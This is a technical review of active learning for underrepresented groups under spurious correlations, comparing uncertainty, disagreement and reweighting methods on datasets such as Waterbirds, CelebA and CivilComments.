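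Tamkin and colleagues built Treeperson from unedited photographs. In the training set, about 90% of the images with people contain a building, and about 90% of those without people contain trees. The learner again selected a disproportionate share of the images that break these patterns, but the model still classified at most about half of them correctly, so finding rare examples was not enough to remove the shortcut. On Amazon, accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile rose by 2.5 points, more than average accuracy did. The Amazon and iWildCam tests also involve new reviewers and new camera locations, respectively, so they test more than subpopulation shift.

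iWildCam has 182 classes, which makes it the only one of the three image datasets on which the uncertainty rules can differ. All three did better than random choice, and Tamkin and colleagues found a slight advantage for margin.

The benefit of uncertainty on Waterbirds also grew with the strength of the correlation between bird and background. As the researchers raised the share of images with matching backgrounds from 50% to 95%, accuracy fell much more with random choice than with uncertainty. The learner using uncertainty queried images with mismatched backgrounds at a growing multiple of their share in the pool.

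### Without pretraining, the benefit disappears

When Tamkin and colleagues started the same networks from random weights, querying uncertain examples did not help or reduced accuracy, even after they tried a range of training settings. On Waterbirds, the network started from random weights favoured pictures with water backgrounds in its queries. These pictures include many waterbirds on water but leave out the rarest group, waterbirds on land.

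They suggest that pretraining helps because it makes the relevant features *linearly separable*, meaning that a linear classifier can tell them apart. To test this, they fitted a linear classifier to the networks' features, using equal numbers of images for each of the four combinations of bird and background, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The reported average accuracy is 40% with pretraining and 31% without. These figures match an average weighted by each group's share of the Waterbirds training set, which is mostly landbirds on land. Counting each group equally gives a larger difference, with 47% for pretraining and 28% without. For waterbirds on land, accuracy is 63% with pretraining and 19% without.

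This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because pretraining also changes other things, such as how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The type of pretraining also matters. A BiT model pretrained on a smaller set of photographs did no better than random choice on iWildCam. A deeper network brought no clear advantage. Even the standard pretrained model gave no benefit on Camelyon17 tumour images or on satellite photographs, which look very different from its pretraining data.

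### Training a model to predict its own weak spots

If ordinary training leaves too little information about rare groups in a network's features, another solution is to change the training. *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-Play* (Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem of *feature collapse*. A network may keep only the features that separate the classes in its training data and discard others that would reveal an unusual example. It can then be very confident about inputs unlike any it has seen.

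Their method, *introspective self-play*, adds a second output to the network. This output predicts whether an example belongs to an underrepresented group. If $b$ is 1 for such an example and 0 otherwise, the training loss is

$$L\big(y, f_y(x)\big) + L_b\big(b, f_b(x)\big)$$

The class output $f_y$ and the new output $f_b$ use the same features $h(x)$, so the network has to keep information that distinguishes rare groups even if it does not help to predict the class. Liu and colleagues prove that, when training succeeds perfectly,

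$$\lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert \ge \frac{1}{\lVert \beta_b \rVert}\left|\log\frac{o_b(x_1)}{o_b(x_2)}\right|$$

Here $o_b(x)$ is the ratio of the input's likelihood among rare groups to its likelihood among the rest, and $\beta_b$ contains the weights of the new output. A minority example and a majority example must therefore lie some distance apart in the features. The guaranteed distance shrinks if $\beta_b$ is large, so the theorem does not ensure a useful separation.

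When no group labels are available, the method estimates $b$ in three steps:

1. Split the labelled data into parts and train several models, each on only some of the parts.
2. For each example, average the predictions of the models that trained on it.
3. Measure how far the predictions of the other models are from this average.

Suppose the models that trained on a high-earning woman's record give "high income" an average probability of 0.9, while two models that did not train on it give 0.2 and 0.3. The average gap is 0.65, which suggests that the models can fit this record but cannot predict its label from the rest of the data. A wrongly labelled record should have a small gap, because well-regularised models make the same prediction whether or not they trained on it. But if the models memorise wrong labels, those records will also have large gaps.

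### Results on census and toxicity data

Liu and colleagues tested the method on census records, where the rare groups are women and non-white people with high incomes, and on comments from CivilComments. An ensemble of ten networks queried examples over eight rounds, until about half of the training data had labels. The table shows the share of rare-group examples that were labelled, followed by the final model's worst-group accuracy.

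| How the learner chose examples | Group labels | Census: rare examples found | Census: worst group | Toxicity: rare examples found | Toxicity: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Yes | 47.5% | 65.9% | 55.6% | 49.0% |
| Uncertainty, ordinary training | No | 79.1% | 65.8% | 85.2% | 53.9% |
| Uncertainty, Just Train Twice | No | 83.9% | 69.5% | 86.6% | 57.1% |
| Uncertainty, self-play with estimated $b$ | No | 83.9% | 75.3% | 86.7% | 59.7% |
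| Uncertainty, self-play with true groups | Yes | 90.7% | 77.4% | 90.5% | 50.6% |

Ordinary training already found many more rare examples than random choice did. High earners are the smaller class in the census data, so part of this difference may come from uncertainty about who has a high income, regardless of sex or race.

Self-play with estimated $b$ found almost exactly as many rare examples as Just Train Twice but had higher worst-group accuracy, probably because each method also supplied the weights for training the final model, and the self-play estimates made better weights. Group labels helped on the census data but not on the comments. Liu and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement on the comments to incomplete annotation, since the group labels leave out comments on which annotators disagreed about whether an identity was mentioned.

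A further test kept the weights for the final model the same and changed only the selected data. The score was the mean of average and worst-group accuracy. On the census data, with weights based on the estimated gaps, it was 69.2% for random examples, 69.4% for margin and 77.0% for the network's *predictive variance*, which is high for examples far from the training data in the network's features. On the comments, it was 77.6% for random examples and 75.8% for margin. Margin thus brought little or no benefit over random choice, even though it had found about 80% of the rare census examples.

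### Whether a biased model's uncertainty favours the majority

Ng and colleagues expect a biased model's uncertainty to favour the majority, because such a model puts its decision boundary in the wrong place. Tamkin and colleagues found the opposite. The seed sets, correlations and networks in the main experiments are as follows:

| Experiment | Seed labels | Share of examples that fit the shortcut | Network | Uncertain queries, compared with the pool |
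|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues, Waterbirds | 40 | 95% | ResNet-50, pretrained | More of both minority groups |
| Tamkin and colleagues, Waterbirds | 40 | 95% | ResNet-50, not pretrained | More water backgrounds only |
| Ng and colleagues, CelebA | 100 | 96% | ResNet-50, pretrained, last layer only | More minority examples |
| Chew and Wang, Dominoes | 4,500 | 96% | ResNet-18, pretrained | 36% minority examples, compared with 4% for random choice |

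The pretrained experiments of Tamkin and colleagues and of Ng and colleagues are similar in all three respects, both use a network from the BiT family, and their measurements agree. On CelebA, the minority's share of Ng and colleagues' labelled set grew under every rule except random choice and CoreSet, so selecting by margin found minority images. Ng and colleagues base their claim that uncertainty favours the majority on a diagram of a two-dimensional classifier, and their own results contradict it.

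The argument could still be right for a model that has learned only the shortcut, as in the row with $c = 0$. The network without pretraining comes closest to this case, and selecting by its uncertainty missed the rarest group. But pretraining isn't always necessary for uncertainty to work. Ng and colleagues' network for Coloured MNIST had none, and in one setup where each minority group had a 5% share, margin did about as well as AL-STD in the early rounds. That seed set of 2,000 images contained about 100 from each minority group, and digits are easy to learn.

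A large seed set seems to matter more for what the queried labels can achieve than for which examples the learner finds. Although low-confidence queries brought in many more minority examples in the experiments of Chew and Wang, accuracy on the minority improved on only two of their four datasets when they added the queries to the training data in the usual way:

| Dataset | Random choice | Least confidence |
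|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 25.4% | 40.6% |
| Waterbirds | 43.8% | 49.6% |
| SpuCo | 33.4% | 30.5% |
| CivilComments | 40.1% | 40.3% |

The drop on SpuCo, a dataset of birds and dogs, is within the variation between runs. The gain of about 6 points on Waterbirds is much smaller than the 25 points that Tamkin and colleagues found on conflicting images. The datasets and networks differ, but the larger seed set here is a plausible reason. The 500 queries are only a tenth of the final labelled set, whereas the 320 queries in Tamkin and colleagues' experiment were almost nine tenths of theirs.

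### When disagreement adds to entropy

Disagreement is one of the two parts of entropy, so ranking by disagreement alone ignores the information in the other part. In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) examined how much this matters when people can review only a small share of a classifier's decisions. They kept an ensemble's predictions fixed and changed only the order in which reviewers would see the cases.

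In their simulated data, model $m$ gives each case the score

$$a_m = y\mu + u + \varepsilon_m$$

Here $y$ is the true class, written as −1 or 1, and $\mu$ is the strength of the evidence for it. The term $u$ is an ambiguity that affects all the models, and $\varepsilon_m$ is a random error specific to one model. These errors are larger in some cases than in others. When 10% of the cases could be reviewed, selecting them by disagreement found a smaller share of the ensemble's mistakes than selecting them by entropy in all 40 combinations of ensemble size and error size. The difference ranged from 13 to 65 percentage points.

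Most mistakes in this simulation come from cases where the average score is close to the boundary, which entropy ranks first. Disagreement also gives high ranks to cases where the models' scores vary widely but their average is clearly on one side. Bernardino and Aparicio prove that, once the average score is known, the spread of the scores can change the estimated probability of a mistake by at most

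$$\frac{0.23\,(\tau_1^2 - \tau_0^2)}{M s^2}$$

where $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$ are the standard deviations of the individual errors in the two kinds of case, and $s$ is that of the shared ambiguity. For $s = 0.5$, $\tau_0 = 0.3$ and $\tau_1 = 0.9$, the limit is 22 points with three models, 7 with ten and 1 with fifty. The proof applies when the ensemble classifies by its average score, whereas the simulations average probabilities.

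These results are a reason for caution about ordinary ensembles, whose members differ only by chance. They are weaker evidence about pairs such as those in AL-STD or DivDis, which researchers build to differ in their use of the shortcut. The simulations also contain no trained networks, and they count mistakes found, not improvement after retraining.

### Direct comparisons

Two studies compare disagreement between models with single-model or average uncertainty on rare groups, and their results are opposite. In Ng and colleagues' experiments, AL-STD found minority images faster than margin did, though with the help of group labels. In Liu and colleagues' census experiment, selecting by the diversity of the ten networks' predictions found 28% to 33% of the rare examples, compared with 78% to 87% for margin and 47.5% for random choice.

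One likely reason is that members of an ordinary ensemble can all rely on the same shortcut, whereas reweighting pushes the two models in AL-STD to differ systematically on minority examples. It is still unclear why the census ensemble did worse than random choice.

Other studies omit either disagreement or uncertainty. Neither Tamkin and colleagues nor Chew and Wang tested a disagreement rule. The SELF experiments compared disagreement with random choice and with misclassified examples, but not with uncertainty, and the DivDis experiments compared it only with random choice. No study tests AL-STD, SELF, DivDis and margin on the same pool with the same pretrained network and annotation budget.

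### Blurring the image

A single model can also provide a form of disagreement if its prediction changes when the learner alters the input. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds until it fitted the training data, then blurred each training image and checked whether the predicted class changed. The blur removes fine detail but keeps broad shapes and colours.

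The prediction changed for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, compared with 7.3% and 3.5% in the majority groups. The test flagged 462 images, of which 169 (37%, its precision) came from the minority groups. Those 169 were 70% of all minority images (its recall). Random choice would have a precision of 5%.

Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the network with equal sampling from the four resulting sets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when he used the true groups. This is a large gain from a simple test, but it comes from one dataset and one run.

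It's also unclear whether the test would work for active learning. Kumar's explanation is that the network has memorised the minority images individually, which makes its predictions for them fragile, but a network cannot have memorised unlabelled images in a pool. Blurring might still work there for another reason, though Kumar did not test this. It can hide the details of the bird while leaving the background recognisable, so the sharp and blurred versions would act like the bird model and the background model in the earlier example.

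### What random labels are good for

Random choice is a strong rival. Tifrea and colleagues note that uncertainty-based selection often gives no better average accuracy than random choice, though they find that it helps the worst group. SELF also kept about four fifths of its gain with randomly chosen examples. A large improvement from active learning is therefore little evidence about the selection rule unless the paper includes a random baseline.

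*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (McEwen, Zhang and Stowell, 2026) reviewed 164 studies of machine learning for wildlife recordings and images, and found that reports of reduced labelling effort often lacked a random baseline or results for each class. Most of the studies also simulated the annotator with existing labels, which hides the extra time experts need to label the ambiguous examples that uncertainty rules tend to select.

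Random labels are also useful for measuring a model's accuracy. Actively chosen examples are unsuitable for this because uncertain examples are harder than average, so error rates estimated from them are too high. McEwen and colleagues recommend separate budgets for training and validation labels. For rare groups, the validation budget can be larger than the training budget. If a group makes up 5% of the data, 1,000 random labels include about 50 of its examples, and an accuracy of 80% measured on these has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points.

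## How the new labels are used in training

A selection rule can find many minority examples without improving the model, so the benefit of a query also depends on how training uses the label. On CivilComments, Chew and Wang found that CoreSet, BADGE and least confidence did no better than random choice when they added the queried comments to the seed set and retrained. Accuracy on minority comments was about 40% under every rule, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two classes, so the model still mostly followed the shortcut.

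### Dilution

The standard procedure adds the queried batch $D_q$ to the labelled set $D_0$ and minimises the average loss over both:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{|D_q|}{|D_0|+|D_q|}\,L_{D_q}(\theta) + \frac{|D_0|}{|D_0|+|D_q|}\,L_{D_0}(\theta)$$

With 100 new labels and 4,500 old ones, the new batch has a weight of 100/4,600, or 2.2%. After five such batches, the queried labels have a combined weight of 10%. Chew and Wang call this effect dilution.

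At first, the new examples influence training more than their weight suggests, because the model gets many of them wrong. If their average loss is ten times that of the old examples, they account for 18% of the total loss. But a large network can memorise them, which removes that loss, and they then have almost no further effect. The old examples also dilute the new ones much less when the seed set is small, such as the 40 labels that Tamkin and colleagues used.

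There are several ways to give the new labels more influence. The table compares them for the first batch of 100.

| Use of the new labels | Their weight in the training objective | Part of the network that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Add them to the 4,500 and retrain | 2% | All layers |
| Add them, each with 45 times the usual weight | 50% | All layers |
| Finetune on them alone, as SELF does | 100% | Last layer |
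| Test each training step on them separately | 50% | All layers |

DivDis avoids the problem in another way, since it uses the labels only to choose between two finished heads.

### Giving the new labels more weight

Extra weight matters mainly early in training. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under ordinary training, the network could distinguish the two common classes by step 40 and common classes from rare ones by step 150, but it only began to separate the two rare classes around step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it learned all these distinctions by about step 70.

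They explain the delay with a simplified model in which the network can fit any labels. If common classes are $R$ times as large as rare ones, the network takes about $\sqrt{R}$ times as long to tell two rare classes apart as two common ones, or 3.2 times as long for $R = 10$. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size remove the delay. But the weighted and unweighted models end up making the same predictions on the training data, which fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that the effect of weights fades. The analysis concerns rare classes and includes no spurious feature, so applying it to minority groups is an extrapolation.

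Long training with weights can even do harm. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, finetuned image and text networks until they fitted the training data almost perfectly. They balanced the classes by weighting the rare class more heavily or sampling it more often. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training with both methods and ended no higher than without balancing. They believe the networks overfitted the smallest group in the rare class, such as blond men, because each of its examples had so much influence. Stopping at the right moment seemed to prevent the collapse, but finding that moment normally requires validation data with group labels.

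Weights based on the true groups carry the same danger. Hill and colleagues sampled or weighted the groups equally and again saw worst-group accuracy collapse on CelebA and CivilComments. Giving a hundred queried examples 45 times the usual weight could cause the same collapse.

Discarding majority examples avoids this repetition, but a learner without group labels can only balance the classes, which may remove examples from small groups. On Waterbirds, cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds would keep only about 56 of the 184 landbirds shown on water. In the 2024 experiments, a compromise beat the three simpler ways of balancing classes on Waterbirds and CivilComments. It discards part of the larger class and then samples the smaller class more often to make up the remaining difference.

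Weights can also vary between examples. Automatic feature reweighting, which Hill and colleagues analyse, retrains the last layer with a weight for each held-out example $i$ proportional to

$$\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the original model's probability for the correct class, $\beta_{y_i}$ corrects for class size, and $\gamma$ is a setting. With $\gamma = 4$, an example whose correct class had a probability of 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of one in the same class with 0.9. Hill and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly because it gives minority groups more weight without needing their labels. As with selection by misclassification, however, wrong labels would also get high weights.

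### How many minority examples the last layer needs

Finetuning the last layer on only the queried examples keeps the seed set from diluting them, but majority examples can still outnumber the rest within the queried batch. LaBonte and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of imbalance in the 2023 paper that introduced SELF. They started with a held-out set that had equal numbers from each group, then replaced part of the worst group with other examples of the same class. On CelebA, keeping 25% of the worst group meant 23 blond men and 161 blond women, with 92 portraits in each of the other groups. They always balanced the classes during retraining.

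| Worst-group data kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training, no retraining) | 72.4% | 44.1% | 63.8% | 67.4% |
| 2.5% | 53.5% | 61.1% | 75.3% | 67.3% |
| 25% | 73.6% | 78.2% | 75.5% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 83.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 67.9% |
| 100% | 90.4% | 88.7% | 76.1% | 68.3% |
| Share of the full improvement reached at 25% | 6.7% | 76.5% | 95.1% | 44.4% |

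The paper reports that, on average, 67% of the improvement came from using the first quarter of the worst-group data, but the four values in its detailed results average 56%. Neither average shows the large differences between the datasets. On MultiNLI, the full improvement is 0.9 points, which is less than the variation between runs, so that dataset's figure of 44.4% means little.

On CivilComments, almost all of the improvement had appeared at 2.5%. On CelebA, about two blond men were enough for a gain of 17 points. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the last layer much about the worst group, and most of these early gains probably come from balancing the classes, which requires only class labels. Results from retraining on the whole held-out set support this explanation: class balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 41.9% to 73.7% on CelebA and from 57.6% to 80.4% on CivilComments.

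The opposite happened on Waterbirds. Retraining with 2.5% of the worst-group data lowered accuracy by 19 points, and even with 25%, accuracy only about matched that of ordinary training. The held-out set was so small that the lower percentages amounted to fewer than ten worst-group images. The number of minority examples therefore matters as well as their share, and a learner that retrains the last layer on its first few queries could make the model worse.

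Retraining the last layer also seems to work better on examples that the rest of the network has not trained on. LaBonte and colleagues compared retraining it on the original training data with retraining it on a part they had held out. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 61.9% with the original data and 77.9% with the held-out data. On CelebA, it was 66.9% and 73.0%. The comparison somewhat favours the held-out data, because its figures are the best of four ways to split the dataset. Still, the results are a reason to keep queried examples out of the first stage of training.

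If the queried batch remains skewed, weights may not correct it. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive the weight that gives two classes equal error when only the last layer is retrained. Let $\pi$ be the rarer class's share of the data and $\delta$ the number of features divided by the number of examples. For a squared loss and normally distributed features, each example of the rarer class needs the weight

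$$\rho = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. With $\pi = 0.2$ and five examples per feature ($\delta = 0.2$), this ratio gives a weight of 4, but the correct weight is 7. As $\delta$ approaches $2\pi$, the required weight grows without limit, and when $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi$, no weight makes the errors equal.

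With the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, 500 queries give $\delta = 4.1$, well outside the range where the formula applies. Real features overlap, so their effective number is smaller, and the theory covers classes instead of groups. Even so, the theory suggests that a small batch needs to contain enough minority examples from the start, because weighting cannot make up for their absence.

### Testing each training step on the new labels

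Chew and Wang propose *cumulative active meta-learning* (CAML), which trains the whole network but keeps the queries separate from the seed set. It tests whether a training step on the old data also improves predictions on the new batch. Meta-learning methods adjust how a model learns so that what it learns from one dataset carries over to another.

After $n$ rounds of queries, the training objective is

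$$L_n(\theta) = L_{D_0}(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{D_i}\big(\theta - \eta \nabla L_{i-1}(\theta)\big)$$

where $D_0$ is the seed set, $D_i$ is the batch from round $i$, and $\eta$ is the size of a trial step. Each update of the network works as follows:

1. Draw a few examples from the seed set and a few from every queried batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the seed examples.
3. Take a trial step with this gradient, and compute the gradient of the loss on the first queried batch from the new position.
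4. Add the two gradients. Return to the starting position, take a trial step with the sum, and compute the gradient on the next queried batch. Continue until every batch has had its turn.
5. Update the network with the sum of all the gradients.

For a small trial step, the first query term is approximately

$$L_{D_1}\big(\theta - \eta\nabla L_{D_0}(\theta)\big) \approx L_{D_1}(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_{D_0}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{D_1}(\theta)$$

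The last part, the *gradient-alignment term*, lowers the objective when the two gradients point in similar directions, so that a step that improves predictions on the seed set also improves them on the queries.

Suppose a model has one weight for the bird and one for the background. A batch of waterbirds on land pushes the bird weight up and the background weight down, in the direction (1, −1). If the seed set mainly pushes the background weight up, in the direction (0.2, 1), the dot product of the two directions is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and the term raises the objective by $0.8\eta$. If the seed set mainly pushes the bird weight up, in the direction (1, 0.2), the dot product is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the term lowers the objective by the same amount. Training therefore moves the network toward settings where learning from the majority improves its use of the bird.

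The algorithm only partly follows this formula. To save computation, it leaves out second derivatives that arise from the trial step, which removes one of the two parts of the alignment term's gradient. The alignment term also vanishes once the network has memorised the queries, because their gradient is then close to zero.

From the second round on, the trial step follows the whole previous objective, including its alignment term. Chew and Wang show that this adds terms linking earlier batches to later ones, which would be absent if each round were a separate task. They do not test a version without these terms, so the benefit of including them is unknown.

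### Results of the new training method

The experiments used a pretrained ResNet-18 for images and BERT for text. They trained a new model in each of the five rounds, for 100 passes through the data, and all results are averages over three runs. In Dominoes, the model must recognise ten kinds of object, each usually paired with its own handwritten digit. The table gives minority accuracy after standard retraining and after CAML.

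| Selection rule | Minority share of queries | Dominoes, standard | Dominoes, CAML | CivilComments, standard | CivilComments, CAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.6% | 25.4% | 29.1% | 40.1% | 49.2% |
| Least confidence | 35.8% | 40.6% | 53.3% | 40.3% | 58.0% |
| BADGE | 30.0% | 40.5% | 54.9% | 40.3% | 62.7% |
| CoreSet | 54.4% | 41.0% | 68.8% | 39.1% | 63.1% |

Chew and Wang report the minority shares when explaining the Dominoes results, and the shares on CivilComments may differ. On Dominoes, CoreSet found far more minority examples than the other rules, but accuracy after standard retraining was almost the same for all three informed rules. With CAML, CoreSet was about 14 points ahead. On the other two datasets, the largest gains came with BADGE, from 39.1% to 69.0% on Waterbirds and from 33.5% to 47.8% on SpuCo.

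None of the rules compares the predictions of several models, so these results are only indirect evidence about disagreement. A batch chosen by disagreement might benefit in the same way if it contained as many minority examples, but nobody has tested this. CoreSet's success may not carry over to other datasets, since it did not raise the minority's share in Ng and colleagues' CelebA experiments.

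It is unclear how much of CAML's improvement comes from its trial training steps and how much from the extra weight it gives queried examples. Each batch of 100 queried examples gets its own full loss term, so a queried example counts 45 times as much as a seed example. After five rounds, queried examples have five sixths of the total weight, instead of the tenth they would have if all examples counted equally. With CoreSet on Dominoes, this raises the minority's weight from about 9% to about 46%. Setting $\eta$ to zero would keep these weights and remove the trial steps, but the paper does not include this comparison.

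Two results suggest that extra weight on the minority explains only part of CAML's gains. CAML raised accuracy on CivilComments by 9 points even when queries were chosen at random. Random queries contain about the same minority share as the seed set, so giving them extra weight hardly changes the balance. CAML also raised ordinary test accuracy by 6.9 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs without defined minority groups. The paper reports only minority accuracy on the four main datasets, so any loss on the majority is unknown.

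In further tests on Dominoes with BADGE, CAML's advantage over standard retraining grew with stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights that makes memorisation harder), a larger share of minority examples in each batch, and more rounds. Simple upweighting could also produce the last two patterns, because both changes increase the weight of minority examples.

CAML needs one pass through the network for the seed examples and another for each queried batch, so each update takes six passes after five rounds. On one Nvidia A100 processor, a complete run took 6 hours instead of 3.5 on Dominoes, 14 instead of 5 on Waterbirds, 15 instead of 6 on SpuCo, and 5 instead of 3.5 on CivilComments. The extra computing time may cost less than more labels from a medical specialist, but a learner that queries in many small rounds would need an additional pass per update for each round.

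## When selection by disagreement fails

Better training cannot help much if the queried labels carry no information about the rare groups. Models can disagree about examples they could never learn to classify, and comparing models cannot find a group that is missing from the pool. Annotators may also disagree about the right label, or the mix of classes may change after deployment.

### Noise in part of the pool

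*Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty that more labels can remove, such as whether a model should rely on the bird or the background. *Aleatoric* uncertainty remains however many labels the learner collects, for example because a photograph is too dark to show the bird. In theory BALD ignores aleatoric uncertainty, but models with little training may not yet have learned that a dark photograph is ambiguous, so they can still disagree about it.

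Khosla, Chew and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Neural Active Learning on Heteroskedastic Distributions*, tested active learning on pools in which one part is much noisier than the rest. They added randomly labelled images to CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and SVHN (images of house numbers) until the added images made up 80% of each pool. The added images were copies of one black square, squares in 100 colours, or photographs from one of the normal classes. A ResNet-18 started with 2,000 labels and queried 1,000 more in each of ten rounds. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10.

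| Selection rule | Black square: clean images among queries | Black square: accuracy | Noisy class: clean images among queries | Noisy class: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 38.3% | 18% | 32.1% |
| Least confidence | 10% | 32.9% | 11% | 27.0% |
| BALD | 81% | 46.9% | 12% | 31.7% |
| CoreSet | 100% | 47.2% | 94% | 40.3% |
| BADGE | 100% | 47.8% | 81% | 39.3% |
| LHD | 100% | 46.3% | 83% | 40.4% |

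BALD mostly avoided the black square, but when the noise came from real photographs, it queried fewer clean images than random choice did. On SVHN with a noisy class, its accuracy was 43.1%, almost 11 points below random choice. A likely reason is that the black square soon appears with many different labels, so the network learns to predict all classes equally for it, whereas the network can memorise a random label for each photograph.

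The last row of the table shows the researchers' own rule, *loss and hidden state difference* (LHD). It compares the network with a copy whose weights are a moving average of the network's earlier weights. An example scores highly if the two differ in both their loss and their features, and the learner picks a varied batch from the high scorers. Early in training, conflicting labels push the network to a poor answer on noisy examples. That answer changes little afterwards, so the two copies stay similar on those examples. LHD also selects by disagreement, so BALD's failure does not extend to every pair of models. SELF also compares a network with an earlier copy, but LaBonte and colleagues did not test it on a pool like this.

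Khosla and colleagues also trained the network further on unlabelled images that it classified with more than 80% confidence, using its predictions as labels. On the noisy class in CIFAR-10, this raised BALD's share of clean queries from 12% to 80% and its accuracy to 53.0%, compared with 64.3% for LHD. But on the coloured squares, BALD's share of clean queries fell from 19% to 13%.

These pools are extreme. With 20% noise and the extra training, random choice reached 57.2% and the other standard rules reached between 55.0% and 58.4%, although that test left out BALD. The researchers also acknowledge that CoreSet and BADGE did well partly because the pools contained few distinct noisy images. Real noise is more varied, so selecting for variety may not filter it out as easily.

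Later evidence suggests that the difficulty lies in estimating epistemic uncertainty. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) used images with known exact class probabilities, which no one has for real photographs. Selecting by the true epistemic uncertainty gave a 1.6 times larger gain in accuracy than selecting by entropy, and it needed 47.8% fewer queries to reach the same intermediate accuracy. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) used a simple substitute for the true epistemic uncertainty, querying the objects about which the system had received the least label information. This worked better than random choice, while querying by entropy concentrated on ambiguous objects and brought in noisy labels.

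### Outliers that resemble a rare group

An example can have a correct label and still be too hard for the model. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) studied visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. It tested five models on four datasets with a range of selection rules, including BALD, and no rule consistently beat random choice. In one test, half of the 400,000 questions in the VQA-2 dataset served as the seed set, and labelling the other half raised accuracy by only 2%.

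To find the cause, they recorded the probability $p_e$ that a model gave to the correct answer at each of $E$ points during training. Each example then has a confidence and a variability:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\mu)^2}$$

About 25% to 30% of the examples had low values of both, which means that the model got them wrong throughout training. The researchers inspected a random sample of 100 from two datasets. All belonged to a few recognisable types, such as questions that required reading text in the picture ("What is the first word on the black car?") or outside knowledge. The selection rules, including BALD, queried many such examples early on. Current models can read text in pictures, so many of these questions would no longer be outliers.

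When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the half of the pool with the lowest values of $\mu\sigma$, the selection rules became two to three times as label-efficient as random choice. The gain was smaller when they removed 25% or 10%. This result supports their diagnosis, but the filtering can't be used in practice because computing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ requires the correct answer for every example in the pool.

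Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, repeated the test on pairs of sentences. Their pool combined three datasets, and the labelled set grew from 500 examples to 4,000. Removing the 25% of examples with the lowest $\mu\sigma$ raised BALD's accuracy from 65.9% to 68.4% on WANLI, one of the three datasets, and from 74.3% to 75.8% on MultiNLI, which was not in the pool. Accuracy with random selection changed by at most 0.6 points on any test set. The standard deviations are around one point, so the 2.5-point gain on WANLI is more convincing than the 1.5-point gain on MultiNLI.

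They also found that some hard examples are useful. On ANLI, the most difficult of the three datasets, a model trained on medium and hard examples was right 39.1% of the time, compared with 36.9% for one trained on easy and medium examples. On the easier SNLI, the same change lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 76.3%.

*Smart Cuts* (Lan, Menzies and Xu, 2025) bases a method on this diagnosis that needs no labels for the pool. It computes the two measures on the labelled data only, then drops some of the candidates that closely resemble the hardest labelled examples before requesting their labels. In a test on finding security flaws in code, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 8% for one selection rule and 33% for another, though neither rule used disagreement.

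This pruning can remove useful examples from rare groups. Suppose a network with a background shortcut gives the correct class of a waterbird on land a probability of 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.09 at four points in training. Its $\mu\sigma$ is about 0.001, whereas an example whose probability rises from 0.1 through 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.9 has a $\mu\sigma$ of about 0.16. The waterbird would be among the first images the filter removed, although its label is correct and it is the kind of example the learner should be looking for. A person checking some of the rejected images could tell an unreadable photograph from a clear picture of a bird in an unusual place.

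### Wrong labels

Stromberg and colleagues found that a few wrong labels ruin the misclassification version of SELF, so they propose cleaning the labels first. They give each held-out example the majority label of its nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. If 10% of labels are wrong at random and all 11 neighbours truly belong to the same class, the majority label is wrong only 0.03% of the time.

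Most neighbours of an image from a rare group may belong to another class. If six of the 11 neighbours of a waterbird on land are landbirds, the procedure replaces the waterbird's correct label with a wrong one. Stromberg and colleagues note that classes form tight clusters in feature space, but researchers have not observed this for groups. Their method still gave strong worst-group accuracy on several datasets with noisy labels, so such replacements cannot have been common enough there to cancel the benefit.

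Another remedy is to have a second annotator check doubtful labels, but *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) cautions that using several annotators is impractical in fields with few experts. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) instead adds a noise filter to existing selection rules. It recommends uncertainty-based rules when there are hundreds of labels per class and selecting typical examples when there are only a few, because the wrong choice can do worse than random selection. These thresholds can vary, since the pretrained networks of Tamkin and colleagues benefited from uncertainty-based selection with a seed set of only 40 images.

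### Groups that the pool lacks

A learner whose seed set contains no waterbirds on land may still find some in the pool. But if the pool has no minority images either, even labelling all of it would not show whether the bird rule or the background rule is right.

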